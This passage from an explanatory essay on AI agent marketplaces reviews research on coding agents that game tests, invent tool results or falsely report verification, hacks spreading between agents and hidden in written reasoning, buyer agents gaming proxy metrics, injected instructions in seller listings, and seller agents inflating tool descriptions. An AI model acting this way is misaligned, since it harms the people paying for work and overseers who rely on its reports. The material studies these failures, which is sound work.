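Luo and colleagues sort violations into 14 categories, including stored outputs, altered tests and invented tool results. Another 11 categories cover unearned passes without enough evidence of cheating. Many of these passes got through because the checker was weak. On one MCP Atlas task, an agent fetched an article that listed works of art but received only the opening lines. It then stated an artwork's place in the list and named a gallery, though neither was in the text it received, and the grader gave it full credit. On a test-writing task, an agent passed after writing seven working tests in a new file, although the grading criteria called for an existing one.

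Unearned passes without clear evidence of cheating can outnumber the violations. OpenAI's older GPT-5.1 Codex had violations on only 2% of its passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks, but another 28% were unearned without such evidence. For Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, the corresponding figures were 10% and 38%. The 38% figure is based on just 21 tasks, and the researchers' margin of error runs from 21% to 59%.

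It is sometimes hard to divide the blame between agent and checker. In one task, the instructions said that a program should fill in a missing version number as "1.0", while an existing test expected it to stay empty. The agent followed the instructions, saw the test fail and undid its change. It then reported that it had verified every requirement. Luo and colleagues class this as a violation because the agent knew that its report was false. But the test was also wrong, and a buyer who gives a seller a test that contradicts the instructions will also push the seller towards the wrong program.

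### Working code that the buyer cannot use

An agent can do the requested work honestly and still deliver something that the buyer can't use as it stands. METR studied this in August 2025 using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, each of which had taken the original developers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests, and METR discarded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online. Gaming is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

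About 38% of the attempts passed the developers' tests. METR's staff examined 15 attempts, four of which had passed, and judged that the projects could not accept any of the 15 without further work. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing attempt, about a third of the time the original work took.

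Four passing attempts are too few to establish a rate. Both projects have stricter standards than a small firm would need for its invoices. The study was also harsh because it didn't measure how often its reviewers would have rejected human work.

In METR's 2026 review of patches for SWE-bench Verified, project maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. Four maintainers examined 296 patches by AI systems and 47 by people, without being told which were which. They approved only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had already accepted, so METR measured the AI systems against that 68% instead of a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the share of tasks that an agent completed to the maintainers' satisfaction averaged 24 percentage points below its test score.

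Maintainers rejected some of the passing patches for poor style, which a buyer may be happy to overlook. They rejected others because the patch broke another part of the program or didn't fix the reported problem, which a buyer is unlikely to accept.

### Can one agent pick up the habit from another?

Seller agents may learn from each other's code, and one seller may run several agents that share their work. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, Meta and Duke University, 2026) tested whether shortcuts spread this way. The researchers first produced agents that cheat. They gave small open models documents about the testing software, then trained them with rewards for passing tests that a program could fool. The models learned to make the software report success for code that did not solve the problem.

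An agent without this training then saw some of the cheating agent's passing work on other tasks and wrote its own program. Hu and colleagues counted a program as a hack only if it used one of three known tricks, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter check. Among agents given ten examples, hacks made up 84.9% of submissions from Claude Opus 4.7, 76.5% from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17.4% from Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% from GPT-5.5.

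Those figures come from a trick that looks like ordinary test configuration. When the examples used a trick that looked out of place in a solution, the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 was only 18.6%. A low rate on the first try could be misleading, because GPT-5.5 went on to produce a hack in about a quarter of cases after it failed and received an error report.

The researchers also set up chains, in which each agent learned from the passing work of the one before and the original cheat took part only at the start. They derived a condition for whether hacks will spread. Let *x* be the share of hacks among the passing programs that agents pass on, and let each new agent read *k* of them. When *x* is small, the chance that it sees a hacked example is about *kx*. If it copies such a hack with probability θ and solves a task honestly with probability *u*, the share of hacks in the next round is roughly

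*x*′ = (*k*θ/*u*) × *x*

Hacks spread if *k*θ/*u* is above 1 and die out if it is below 1, where *k* is the number of examples, θ is the chance of copying, and *u* is the share of tasks that agents solve honestly. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, the ratio is 5 × 0.1/0.8 ≈ 0.6 when agents solve 80% of the tasks honestly, but 5 × 0.1/0.3 ≈ 1.7 when they solve only 30%. Hacks are therefore most likely to spread on hard tasks, because agents have fewer honest solutions to learn from.

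The experiments broadly fit this account. On tasks that an agent could solve honestly at most half the time, hacks often persisted long after the agent that first cheated had left. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the hacks became more common and the code comments justifying them became more persuasive.

Agents can pass on a shortcut without sharing any code. When a cheating agent wrote plans for others to carry out, every model tested as a coder produced some hacks. Plans from an ordinary agent led to hacks on at most 1% of problems. A cheating agent may also attract more work, since several models that assigned tasks chose it more often than an otherwise identical agent that lacked its training.

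These results show that the habit can spread, but they don't measure how often it does in practice. Hu and colleagues deliberately created the original cheats, and hardly any hacks spread from agents that had only read the documents or only had the reward training. Competing sellers may also keep their code private, though an agent could still come across hacks in public code.

Asking the agent to explain its work is a poor safeguard. One of the two cheating agents tested left out or disguised nearly all its hacks in its written reasoning. A separate reviewing agent blocked most of the hacked programs but also rejected some genuine ones. Most reviewers let more hacks through when they knew the program had passed its tests.

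## What goes wrong when buying agents select and pay by score?

Because tests let some bad programs through, a buyer that pays for every pass will pay for some bad work. How much bad work it buys depends on the sellers as well as the tests. Suppose a share *p* of all attempts are sound, sound work passes with probability *s*, and bad work passes with probability *f*. Then *ps* of all attempts are sound and pass, (1 − *p*)*f* are bad and pass, and the share of accepted work that is sound is

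*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Let *s* be 0.95 and *f* be 0.10, so the tests reject one sound module in 20 and accept one bad module in ten. If 60 of 100 attempts are sound, 57 of them pass, as do 4 of the 40 bad ones, and 93% of the accepted modules are sound. If only 10 of 100 attempts are sound, about 9.5 of them pass, as do 9 of the 90 bad ones, and the sound share of accepted modules drops to 51% with the same tests.

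Gaming raises *f*. If the sellers of bad modules wrote them to pass the 20 visible tests, *f* would be close to 1. Then, even if 60 of every 100 attempts were sound, only 59% of the accepted modules would be sound.

Some checks barely separate good work from bad. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to a program in stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply that the agent's own tests passed in about 77% of the stages that passed the hidden tests and about 70% of those that failed them. When the previous stage had failed, only 24.5% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. A buyer should therefore give little weight to a seller's report that its own tests pass, especially if the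 seller is building on faulty code.

Choosing more relevant tests helps, but not enough to make a pass reliable. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of a Qwen coding model when the agent's own check first passed. The agent's patch passed the hidden tests 72% of the time if it had run the test file or module to which the hidden tests belonged, and 60% of the time if it had run other tests from the project.

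### Trying again until something passes

A buyer agent that rejects a module will often order another attempt. Suppose a firm has 100 jobs. On half of them, sellers produce sound work 60% of the time, and on the other half they never do. The buyer agent allows a fixed number of attempts per job and pays for the first one that passes the same tests as before. At the prices in the invoice example, the firm gains 5 on each sound module and loses 11 on each bad one.

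| Attempts allowed per job | Sound modules accepted | Bad modules accepted | Share of accepted modules that are sound | Firm's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5 | 7.0 | 80% | 66 |
| 2 | 39.6 | 12.3 | 76% | 63 |
| 5 | 46.3 | 23.7 | 66% | −29 |
| 10 | 46.7 | 35.8 | 57% | −161 |

About 93% of the modules accepted for solvable jobs are sound, however many attempts the buyer allows. But most solvable jobs pass within an attempt or two, so later attempts go almost entirely to jobs that no seller can do. Each of those attempts has a 10% chance of a false pass, and about 65% of the impossible jobs have a false pass after ten attempts. Allowing ten attempts instead of five adds 0.4 sound modules and 12 bad ones.

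The firm breaks even when 69% of the accepted modules are sound. Of the limits in the table, one attempt works best for the firm, even though it leaves 64 or 65 jobs undone.

A buyer may not know how many attempts a seller made. If the tests are visible, the seller can make ten attempts in private and submit only the one that passes. The buyer sees one delivery and one clean report, but the ten attempts have raised the chance of a false pass on an impossible job from 10% to 65%. The search program that kept the table of stored answers in *SpecBench* worked in much the same way.

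### What repeated attempts yield in practice

Much of the interest in repeated attempts comes from the finding that a model will eventually solve many problems if it tries often enough. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which drew up to 10,000 answers per problem, already warned that software tests can pass wrong answers and fail correct ones.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write small programs for two benchmarks, accepted those that passed the original tests, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to find false passes. Weaker models produced more of them. If a strong model gets 85% of tasks right at the first attempt and only 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, the weak model cannot catch up however often it retries, and a buyer that sees only passes could not tell the two apart.

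The researchers also estimated the quantities in the retry example for one model, Llama 3.1 8B. For this model, 58% of the tasks were easy. It solved those 87% of the time and the rest only 13% of the time. The tests accepted a quarter of its wrong programs. These values imply that about 84% of passes on the first attempt are correct, compared with 58% on the second and only 42% on the third.

The number of attempts a buyer should allow depends on how much harm a bad program does compared with the good a correct one does. When a false pass did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if attempts were free. In the invoice example, the harm is 2.2 times the benefit. If the ratio is high enough, the buyer is better off not ordering the work. False passes rose steeply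 for some models and gradually for others, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, short programs, and human-written tests. The models started over on each attempt, but a current coding agent can read the error report and revise its work. Revision may help after a correct rejection, but a false pass gives the agent no error to work from. In one set of runs in *Done, But Still Working*, 25% to 34% of the runs that passed the agent's own check had a failing patch when they passed, and only 2% to 6% later reached a working one.

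Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the limit on a single job. If *A* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* is the chance that any one attempt passes, the chance of ending up with sound work after *N* attempts is

(*ps*/*A*) × (1 − (1 − *A*)^*N*)

The first factor is the share of accepted work that is sound, and more retries cannot raise it. The second is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. Their product therefore approaches 93% on the solvable jobs in the example and zero on the impossible ones. The formula applies only if attempts at the same job succeed or fail independently, so it would not hold for an agent that learns from its earlier attempts.

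Sending a failed job to a different seller may not help either, because different models tend to fail on the same jobs. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same problems, and the two models' success rates had a correlation of 0.80. Both models are small and old, and newer ones would solve many of these problems, but a buyer can expect a similar pattern on jobs near the limit of its sellers' abilities.

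Recent software work offers some evidence of the same pattern. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an attempt to add tests that would catch false passes on a set of programming tasks. The attempt failed on 81 of the tasks with false passes, most often because every passing patch except the official solution was a false pass, which left no other correct patch to check the new test against. False passes were therefore spread unevenly across tasks.

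### Choosing between different sellers

A buyer agent can collect several pieces of work and choose the best instead of taking the first one that passes. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each task, they collected a patch from each of three models, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared the records of how each model had worked and chose one patch without seeing the hidden tests.

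An ordinary judge gives each piece of work a single score, which produces many ties. Kwok and colleagues averaged 20 possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. A judge that splits its probability between 15 and 16 can then give a score of 15.4. They repeated each comparison eight times and asked the judge separately about the requirements, the output and any signs of errors.

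| How the buyer chooses | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| At random among the three patches | 76.1% |
| Always from Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% |
| By the judge's score | 78.2% |
| Perfectly | 84.4% |

The judge captured about a quarter of the possible improvement over a random choice. It chose a wrong patch on about 31 of the 422 tasks that had at least one correct patch. Its choices solved seven more tasks out of 500 than always using Claude Opus 4.5, a difference small enough to be partly luck. The method did better at choosing among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at command-line tasks, where it raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. Perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%.

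Judging would be harder in a market in at least one respect, because a seller who knew how the judge scored could write patches to score well, while the three models wrote theirs to solve the tasks. The judge had to choose a patch every time, so a buyer that paid for each chosen patch would have paid for a failing one on 21.8% of tasks.

Adding judges doesn't always help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight LLM judges. A majority vote increases the share of accepted work that is good only if it raises the acceptance rate for good work by a larger factor than the rate for bad work. Suppose half of all work is good and a single judge accepts 80% of the good and 40% of the bad, so that 67% of accepted work is good. If a majority vote accepts 90% of the good and 50% of the bad, that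 share falls to 64%. This happened with real judges on the mathematics benchmark but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

Buyer agents also choose badly when they don't compare offers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal and colleagues had customer agents look for the cheapest restaurant or contractor that met a list of requirements. A customer might want a particular dish, outdoor seating and live music, and the purchase was worth nothing if any of these was missing. The agents could ask each business about its prices and services, so quality was much easier to judge than it is for software.

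Customer agents nevertheless chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. They almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering quickly, although the advantage was about 4.5-fold in the contractor market for GPT-4.1, the model that chose later offers most often. These rates measure how strongly agents favored the first proposal but not how much customers lost as a result, since an agent loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers.

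In a separate experiment, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut the total benefit to restaurant customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Bansal and colleagues hypothesize that longer lists led the agents to talk to more unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers. When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

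Some buyers also fell for false claims. The researchers let a business add invented awards, made-up reviews or hidden instructions to its description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent all their payments to a business that told them to ignore its competitors. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current buyers. But wherever these habits persist, a seller would still gain more from a faster reply or a bolder description than from better work.

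### Paying for work the buyer cannot score

A buyer agent that can withhold part of the price can reward quality only if it can recognise quality. Liu and colleagues tested whether buyers can do this in *Diagon*, the simulated market in which agents pay one another for work without seeing its true score. They set up 25 agents, five on each of five inexpensive models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. The five agents on each model had different skills, such as data science or document work. The 234 tasks came from three benchmarks.

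Every agent was both a buyer and a seller. As a buyer, it could not do its own tasks and had to post them to the market. Other agents submitted sealed bids, each with a price and a plan, and the buyer chose one. The winner decided which model would do the work and how much reasoning to pay for, and it kept whatever it saved. After reading the result, the buyer chose how much of the bid to pay, with a minimum of half. The buyer then collected a reward for the task from its principal.

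Each contract covered ten similar tasks, because choosing a seller and settling the pay cost too much to be worthwhile for a single task. Liu and colleagues ran the market ten times for 24 rounds each. Every six rounds they removed the poorest agent and copied the richest.

The market produced better results overall than a version in which agents did their own tasks. The value of the work minus computing costs was 1.58 times as high per completed task and 1.55 times as high per dollar of computing. Completed work was also of higher quality, and wealth was more equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.33 instead of 0.42, on a scale where 0 means that everyone has the same amount. The per-task comparison leaves out unfinished tasks, so part of the market's advantage may come from excluding difficult tasks that no seller took.

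The buyers recognised excellent work and complete failures but were poor at judging the work in between. For results that scored above 0 but below 0.5 out of 1, the correlation between quality and pay was only 0.16. Correlations are usually weaker within a narrow range of scores, but a seller in this range could still expect little extra pay for better work. Buyers also underpaid for 14% of the results that scored at least 0.5, paying less than 95% of the bid.

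Buyers kept whatever they withheld, so it is hard to tell whether they made mistakes or tried to save money. If they were mainly trying to save money, instructions to be honest should have helped. Liu and colleagues told buyers to be honest and cooperative and found no consistent reduction in payment problems. This is only weak evidence of error, because a model trying to save money could also ignore such instructions.

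Showing agents which model they were dealing with had the largest effect of any change. Agents began to trade mostly with others built on the same model, and trade between different models fell sharply. Neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved as expected. A model's name is also a proxy, and these agents seem to have used it to find others like themselves instead of the best seller for the job.

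Replacing agents six times as fast badly reduced both quality and wealth. An agent that will soon be replaced has less reason to build a good record, though faster replacement also disrupted trading relationships. More pressure to make money did not produce better work, at least at this extreme rate.

Buyers who paid in full more reliably tended to end up richer, with a correlation of 0.44. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the market gradually pushes out unfair or careless buyers. But a more capable model might both judge work better and earn more as a seller, which would produce the same correlation without any punishment for underpaying.

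*Diagon* gives little evidence of how sellers would respond to poor judgement over time. To save computing, the researchers stored the result for each combination of task, model and skill and reused it whenever that combination came up. A seller could therefore switch to a cheaper model, but it could not keep rewriting its work until buyers liked it. The buyers in the experiment misjudged work that no seller had tailored to them.

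### When the buyer agent serves a proxy

A buying agent also works for a firm that cannot check everything the agent does. If the firm judges it by something easy to count, such as the number of jobs it closes or the money it saves, the agent can raise that number at the firm's expense.

In the retry example, an agent judged by closed jobs has an incentive to allow as many attempts as possible. Allowing ten attempts per job closes about 83 jobs, compared with about 36 for a single attempt. The agent's measured performance more than doubles, but the firm goes from gaining 66 to losing 161. Sellers of bad work are paid too, so they have no reason to complain.

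A buying agent judged by how much money it saves can harm either side. If it always takes the lowest bid from sellers whose work passes the tests, it will favour gamed modules because they are cheaper to make. The firm will then pay less for something it can hardly use.

The agent can also save money by underpaying the seller. Suppose it agrees to pay 15 under *Diagon*'s rules, receives a sound module and pays only the required 7.5. The seller spent 10, so it loses 2.5. A seller that delivered a gamed module would still make 5.5 on the same payment. If sellers come to expect this treatment, the honest ones have reason to leave or cut their costs, and the agent's savings will eventually leave the firm with worse work. Under the ERC-8183 draft, a client that acts as its own evaluator could recover its whole budget by rejecting good work.

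How much of this happens is uncertain. In *Diagon*, buyers underpaid for adequate work, but the results don't show that they did it to save money. Bansal and colleagues attribute customers' losses in their market to the agents' mistakes, not to a conflict of interest. The researchers had told the agents to get the customer the best result, and the agents still took the first offer.

The argument that buyers game proxies is the same as the argument that sellers do. If a firm keeps the instructions under which its buyer agent closed the most jobs, it may unintentionally select for lenient acceptance. The difference between error and gaming matters as models improve. A more capable buyer should make fewer mistakes in judging work, but if its principal rewards it for closed jobs, it may also get better at closing jobs it should have left open.

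## What happens to a market when claims stop tracking quality?

A buyer agent usually reads sellers' descriptions of their own work before it runs any test. A seller of invoice modules might write that its module handles every layout and currency. This claim is free to make, and the buyer can't check it before paying. Economists call such statements *cheap talk*.

Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. If the seller earned money only on invoices that its module entered correctly, it would gain nothing by attracting a firm whose layouts the module can't read, so buyers could believe its list of supported layouts. But a seller that gets 15 for every sale wants every buyer, including those whose layouts its module can't read. If claiming "handles every layout" brings in customers, sellers of sound and gamed modules will both claim it, and buyers will learn nothing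 from the claim.

Useless descriptions matter less when buyers can tell good work from bad some other way. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof explained what can happen when they can't, using the market for used cars, where a bad car is called a "lemon".

### How good sellers leave

Suppose a share *q* of the invoice modules on offer are sound and the rest only pass the tests. A sound module is worth 20 to the buyer and a gamed one is worth 4, so a module picked blindly is worth on average

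20*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 + 16*q*

A buyer who can't tell sound modules from gamed ones will pay no more than a module's expected value. When *q* is below 0.375, that is less than the 10 it costs to make a sound module, so honest sellers leave rather than lose money on every sale. Buyers then know that only gamed modules remain and pay at most 4. A gamed module costs only 2 to make, so trade continues, but each sale now creates a joint gain of 2 for buyer and seller instead of 10.

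In the example the price is fixed at 15, so buyers stop buying earlier, once *q* falls below 0.6875. If half the modules are sound, a price of 11 would suit both buyers and honest sellers, but at 15 the buyer loses 3 on the average module. The 20 visible tests don't prevent this loss. In the earlier calculation with gamed modules, only 59% of the accepted modules were sound, so the buyer paid 15 for modules worth 13.4 on average.

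If sound work costs some sellers more than others, the sellers of sound work leave the market in stages. Suppose 40 sellers offer gamed modules and 60 offer sound ones. Of the 60, 20 have costs of 10, 20 have costs of 12.5 and 20 have costs of 14. Buyers pay a price equal to the average worth of the modules on sale.

| Sound sellers | Gamed sellers | Share sound | Most a buyer will pay | Who leaves next |
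|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60% | 13.6 | Sound sellers with costs of 14 |
| 40 | 40 | 50% | 12 | Sound sellers with costs of 12.5 |
| 20 | 40 | 33% | 9.3 | Sound sellers with costs of 10 |
| 0 | 40 | 0% | 4 | Nobody |

Each time a group of sellers leaves, the average falls and the next group leaves too. Yet every sound module was worth at least 6 more than it cost. If each seller makes one sale, the total gain from trade falls from 550 to 80.

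A seller of software chooses the quality of each job, while the owner of a used car can't do much about the car's quality. Gaming saves the seller 8 at any price, so *q* can fall even if nobody leaves the market.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies Akerlof's argument to the public directories where agents find one another, and proposes a "trust layer" for them. In its hypothetical opening example, a planning agent hires another agent to summarise the indemnification clauses of a contract. The hired agent runs on a smaller, cheaper model and returns a fluent summary that is wrong. The planner can't see which model did the work, so it puts the summary into the final document.

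### Twenty markets for real tools

Cheap talk theory predicts that sellers will make any claim that wins them business. Tang and colleagues tested whether seller agents do this, using data tools from the Apify store. They searched the store for "Amazon" and "Instagram" and took the ten most used tools for each platform, with no more than one per vendor. They set 360 questions for each platform, each asking for one of 12 fields, such as a price or a follower count, about one of 30 products or accounts. They ran every tool on every product or account before the markets opened, so they knew which tools could answer which questions.

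On Amazon, the best tool answered 92% of the questions and the second best 83%, while four answered none. A buyer that picked at random would have gotten answers to 28% of its questions, and a buyer that always picked a suitable tool would have gotten answers to 98%. On Instagram, these two figures were 35% and 94%.

The buyers were two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, the buyer read ten tool descriptions of up to 300 characters each, listed in random order, and picked one tool. It saw no vendor names, ratings or usage figures, and the researchers told it that all the tools cost the same. It had no memory of earlier questions.

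Each tool had its own seller agent, which could rewrite the tool's description before each of 19 rounds. The seller saw the vendor's original description, the inputs the tool accepts and one real record of its output. It also saw all ten current descriptions and how often buyers had picked each tool in the last round. Its only goal was to be picked more often in the next round. The instructions did not encourage exaggeration or ask for the truth.

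Tang and colleagues ran 20 markets, one for each combination of five seller models, two platforms and two buyers. The seller models were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All ten sellers in a market ran on the same model.

The researchers checked each claim for honesty and accuracy. To measure honesty, they called a claim *unsupported* if the seller listed a field that was missing from the output record it was looking at. To measure accuracy, they called a field *overclaimed* if the seller listed it but the tool returned it for fewer than half of the 30 products or accounts. A seller can be honest but wrong if, for example, it lists a specification table that appears in the sample record but that the tool finds for only ten products.

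The language model Gemini 3.8 Flash marked which fields each description listed. The same model also served as a seller, which could have biased its decisions, but a second judge, Claude Opus 5, agreed with it on 97% of them for a sample of Amazon descriptions and 99% for Instagram.

### Sixteen mild cases and four severe ones

Sellers in all 20 markets began to list more fields, which the researchers call "toolflation". Accuracy fell under every seller model. The vendors' own Amazon descriptions had overclaimed an average of 0.4 fields each. By the last five rounds, that average had risen to between 0.9 and 1.6 under four of the models and to 5.6 under Gemini 3.8 Flash.

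The models differed even more in how often they made unsupported claims. In the final round, the Gemini sellers averaged 4.7 per description on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram, while no other model averaged more than 0.8 on either platform. About half of the Gemini sellers' claims were missing from the record they were given.

The table gives the percentage of questions the chosen tool could answer, averaged over the last five rounds. When Claude Code buys on Amazon, the entries for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash are averages of three runs.

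| Who wrote the descriptions | Amazon, Claude Code buying | Amazon, Codex buying | Instagram, Claude Code buying | Instagram, Codex buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original vendors | 87–88 | 89 | 74 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92 | 91 | 92 | 78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93 | 83 | 89 | 92 |
| Grok 4.6 | 94 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90 | 87 | 75 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 29 | 40 | 40 |

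In the 16 markets with mild inflation, buyers did about as well as before, and did better in 11. Many of the added claims were true, and a longer list of fields helped buyers see which of the capable tools suited a question. Buyers hardly ever chose a tool that could answer almost nothing.

In the four Gemini markets, the success rate fell from about 89% to 30% on Amazon and from 77% to 40% on Instagram, averaged over the two buyers. The sellers had copied the field lists and wording of the most popular tools, until in one round six of the ten Amazon descriptions opened with the same sentence. The buyers then chose the first tool in the list for 61% to 79% of the questions, which was close to choosing at random because the list order was random. In each of these markets, tools that could answer fewer than one question in ten received 867 to 1,926 of the 7,200 choices, compared with at most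 18 in any mild market.

One of these weak tools is a database of contact details for Amazon sellers, which can't answer any of the questions. When Claude Code was the buyer, the Gemini agent selling the tool at first described it as a seller database, and buyers never chose it. From the fourth round, the agent described it as a product scraper, a tool that collects product data from web pages, and listed mostly the same fields as the real product scrapers. Buyers then chose it up to 53 times a round. The agent twice went back to describing it as a seller database, and each time buyers stopped choosing it until the agent copied the scrapers' descriptions again.

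Even mild inflation could hurt the seller of the best tool. The best Amazon tool received about 63% of choices under the vendors' descriptions, but only 21% with DeepSeek sellers. The business went to other capable tools, and buyers' success hardly changed. The best tool lost at least ten percentage points in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform. These figures are averages, and buyers differed widely. With GPT-5.6 Sol sellers on Amazon, the best tool ended up with 90% of Claude Code's choices and 8% of Codex's. The return on money spent making the best tool would therefore have depended largely on which agent read the descriptions.

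### One sentence about accuracy

Tang and colleagues reran some of the Amazon markets for ten rounds, with Claude Code as the buyer, and made one change to the sellers' instructions in each version. In one version, they added a sentence telling sellers to describe only what the tool returns. In another, they replaced the original objective with a statement that the seller's revenue depended entirely on being selected.

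The added sentence nearly eliminated the problem. When Gemini sellers received this sentence, buyers succeeded on 94% of questions over rounds five to nine, compared with 41% under the original instructions. Unsupported claims fell from 3.9 to 0.8 per description. Under the revenue instruction, success fell to 30% and unsupported claims rose to 5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol sellers hardly reacted to either change, and their buyers' success stayed at 92% or 93%.

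So the Gemini sellers could describe their tools accurately when asked. But vendors write their seller agents' instructions, and a vendor whose tool answers nothing loses its customers by adding that sentence. The rerun also gave the sentence to all ten sellers, so it didn't test how an accurate seller would fare among nine that exaggerate.

Only one model produced the severe result, and because each seller model ran in a different program, its maker's own agent software may have contributed. The result appeared on both platforms, with both buyers and in all three repeated runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

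The experiment also left out most of what buyers normally rely on. Tang and colleagues removed prices and reputations so that only the descriptions could change the buyers' choices. An actual buyer that got answers to only three questions in ten would probably start recording which tools worked. The buyer in the experiment also had to pick a tool for every question, and the sellers couldn't withdraw their tools or make them worse. The four severe markets therefore confirm the first half of the lemons argument, in which buyers can no longer tell good from bad, but they can't show whether good sellers would then leave.

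### When buyers can walk away

Erlei and Meub gave their GPT-5.1 buyers that option. Each buyer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and solving it is worth 10. An expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small one. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

In single-round markets, sellers with no special objective asked on average about 5 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. They always planned to supply the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. A buyer who expected this would receive 5 on average and pay 8, losing 3. No buyer bought anything, though buyers did enter when a rule forced sellers to solve the problem.

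When the same agents played 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices and most buyers entered the market, even when buyers couldn't recognise a seller from one round to the next. Cheating continued, and buyers in those markets earned about 103 in total over the 16 rounds, compared with the 102 they would have earned by staying out. Buyers and sellers together earned about 234 out of a possible 384.

This resembles the last row of the table of departing sellers, where bad work keeps selling at a price low enough for buyers to accept. Price competition brought the buyers back without making the work better. According to Erlei and Meub, the buyers paid attention to how low prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave sellers.

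*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a market closer to Akerlof's original, in which 12 seller identities offered used cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds. A single deceiver controlled none, three, six or nine of the identities. It sold only poor cars, each worth about $5,000, and advertised them as better ones. Buyers saw up to five listings at a time, each with a price, a description and the seller's reputation. That reputation came from buyers' votes on whether the seller's earlier descriptions had been accurate. When one of the deceiver's identities fell below 0.3 on the reputation scale of 0 to 1, the deceiver replaced it with a new one, which started at 0.8.

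The deceiver took less than 5% of the market's revenue when it had three false identities, whichever of three models did the buying, and between 10% and 17% when it had nine. Those nine made up 75% of the identities, so the buyers avoided most of the fraud. But they also made fewer purchases, with bids falling from about ten a round to six. Karten and colleagues attribute the drop to buyers skipping suspicious listings. The fall in the number of honest sellers, from nine to three, may also have contributed.

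Buyers could have done better with the information they had. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations and the false identities' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers didn't use the difference consistently. Karten and colleagues then gave buyers the usual price range for each grade of car and warned them that some sellers lie. When the deceiver had six false identities and the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, the deceiver's share of revenue fell by about 30%. The buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even, while making about as many purchases as before.

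These markets are small, and the researchers ran each setting only three times. They also wrote the fraud into the simulation, so the results measure how buyers cope with a deceiver, not how often an agent would become one. Buyers in this market also learn a used car's true quality straight after the sale, but a firm with a faulty invoice module may not learn of the fault for months, and until then its vote would count in the seller's favour.

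### Buyers who misjudge the market

Akerlof's argument assumes that buyers know roughly how much of the work on offer is bad. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 330 people. Each person made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or whether a photograph showed skin cancer. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. A new set of ten appeared after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and stay with it.

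Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. Another group of 30, facing nine lemons, saw both the accuracy label and a rating of each system's training data. Together, the label and the rating identified the good system with certainty.

In earlier studies, people got 50% to 60% of such decisions right on their own. A system picked at random would be right about 68% of the time with three lemons, 45% with six and 23% with nine. Someone who knew these figures would always delegate with three lemons and never with six or nine. Participants who saw only names, or who saw accuracy labels, delegated about 60%, 48% and 33% of their decisions in the three cases. Those who saw only names overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine,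 and thirty rounds of feedback barely corrected them.

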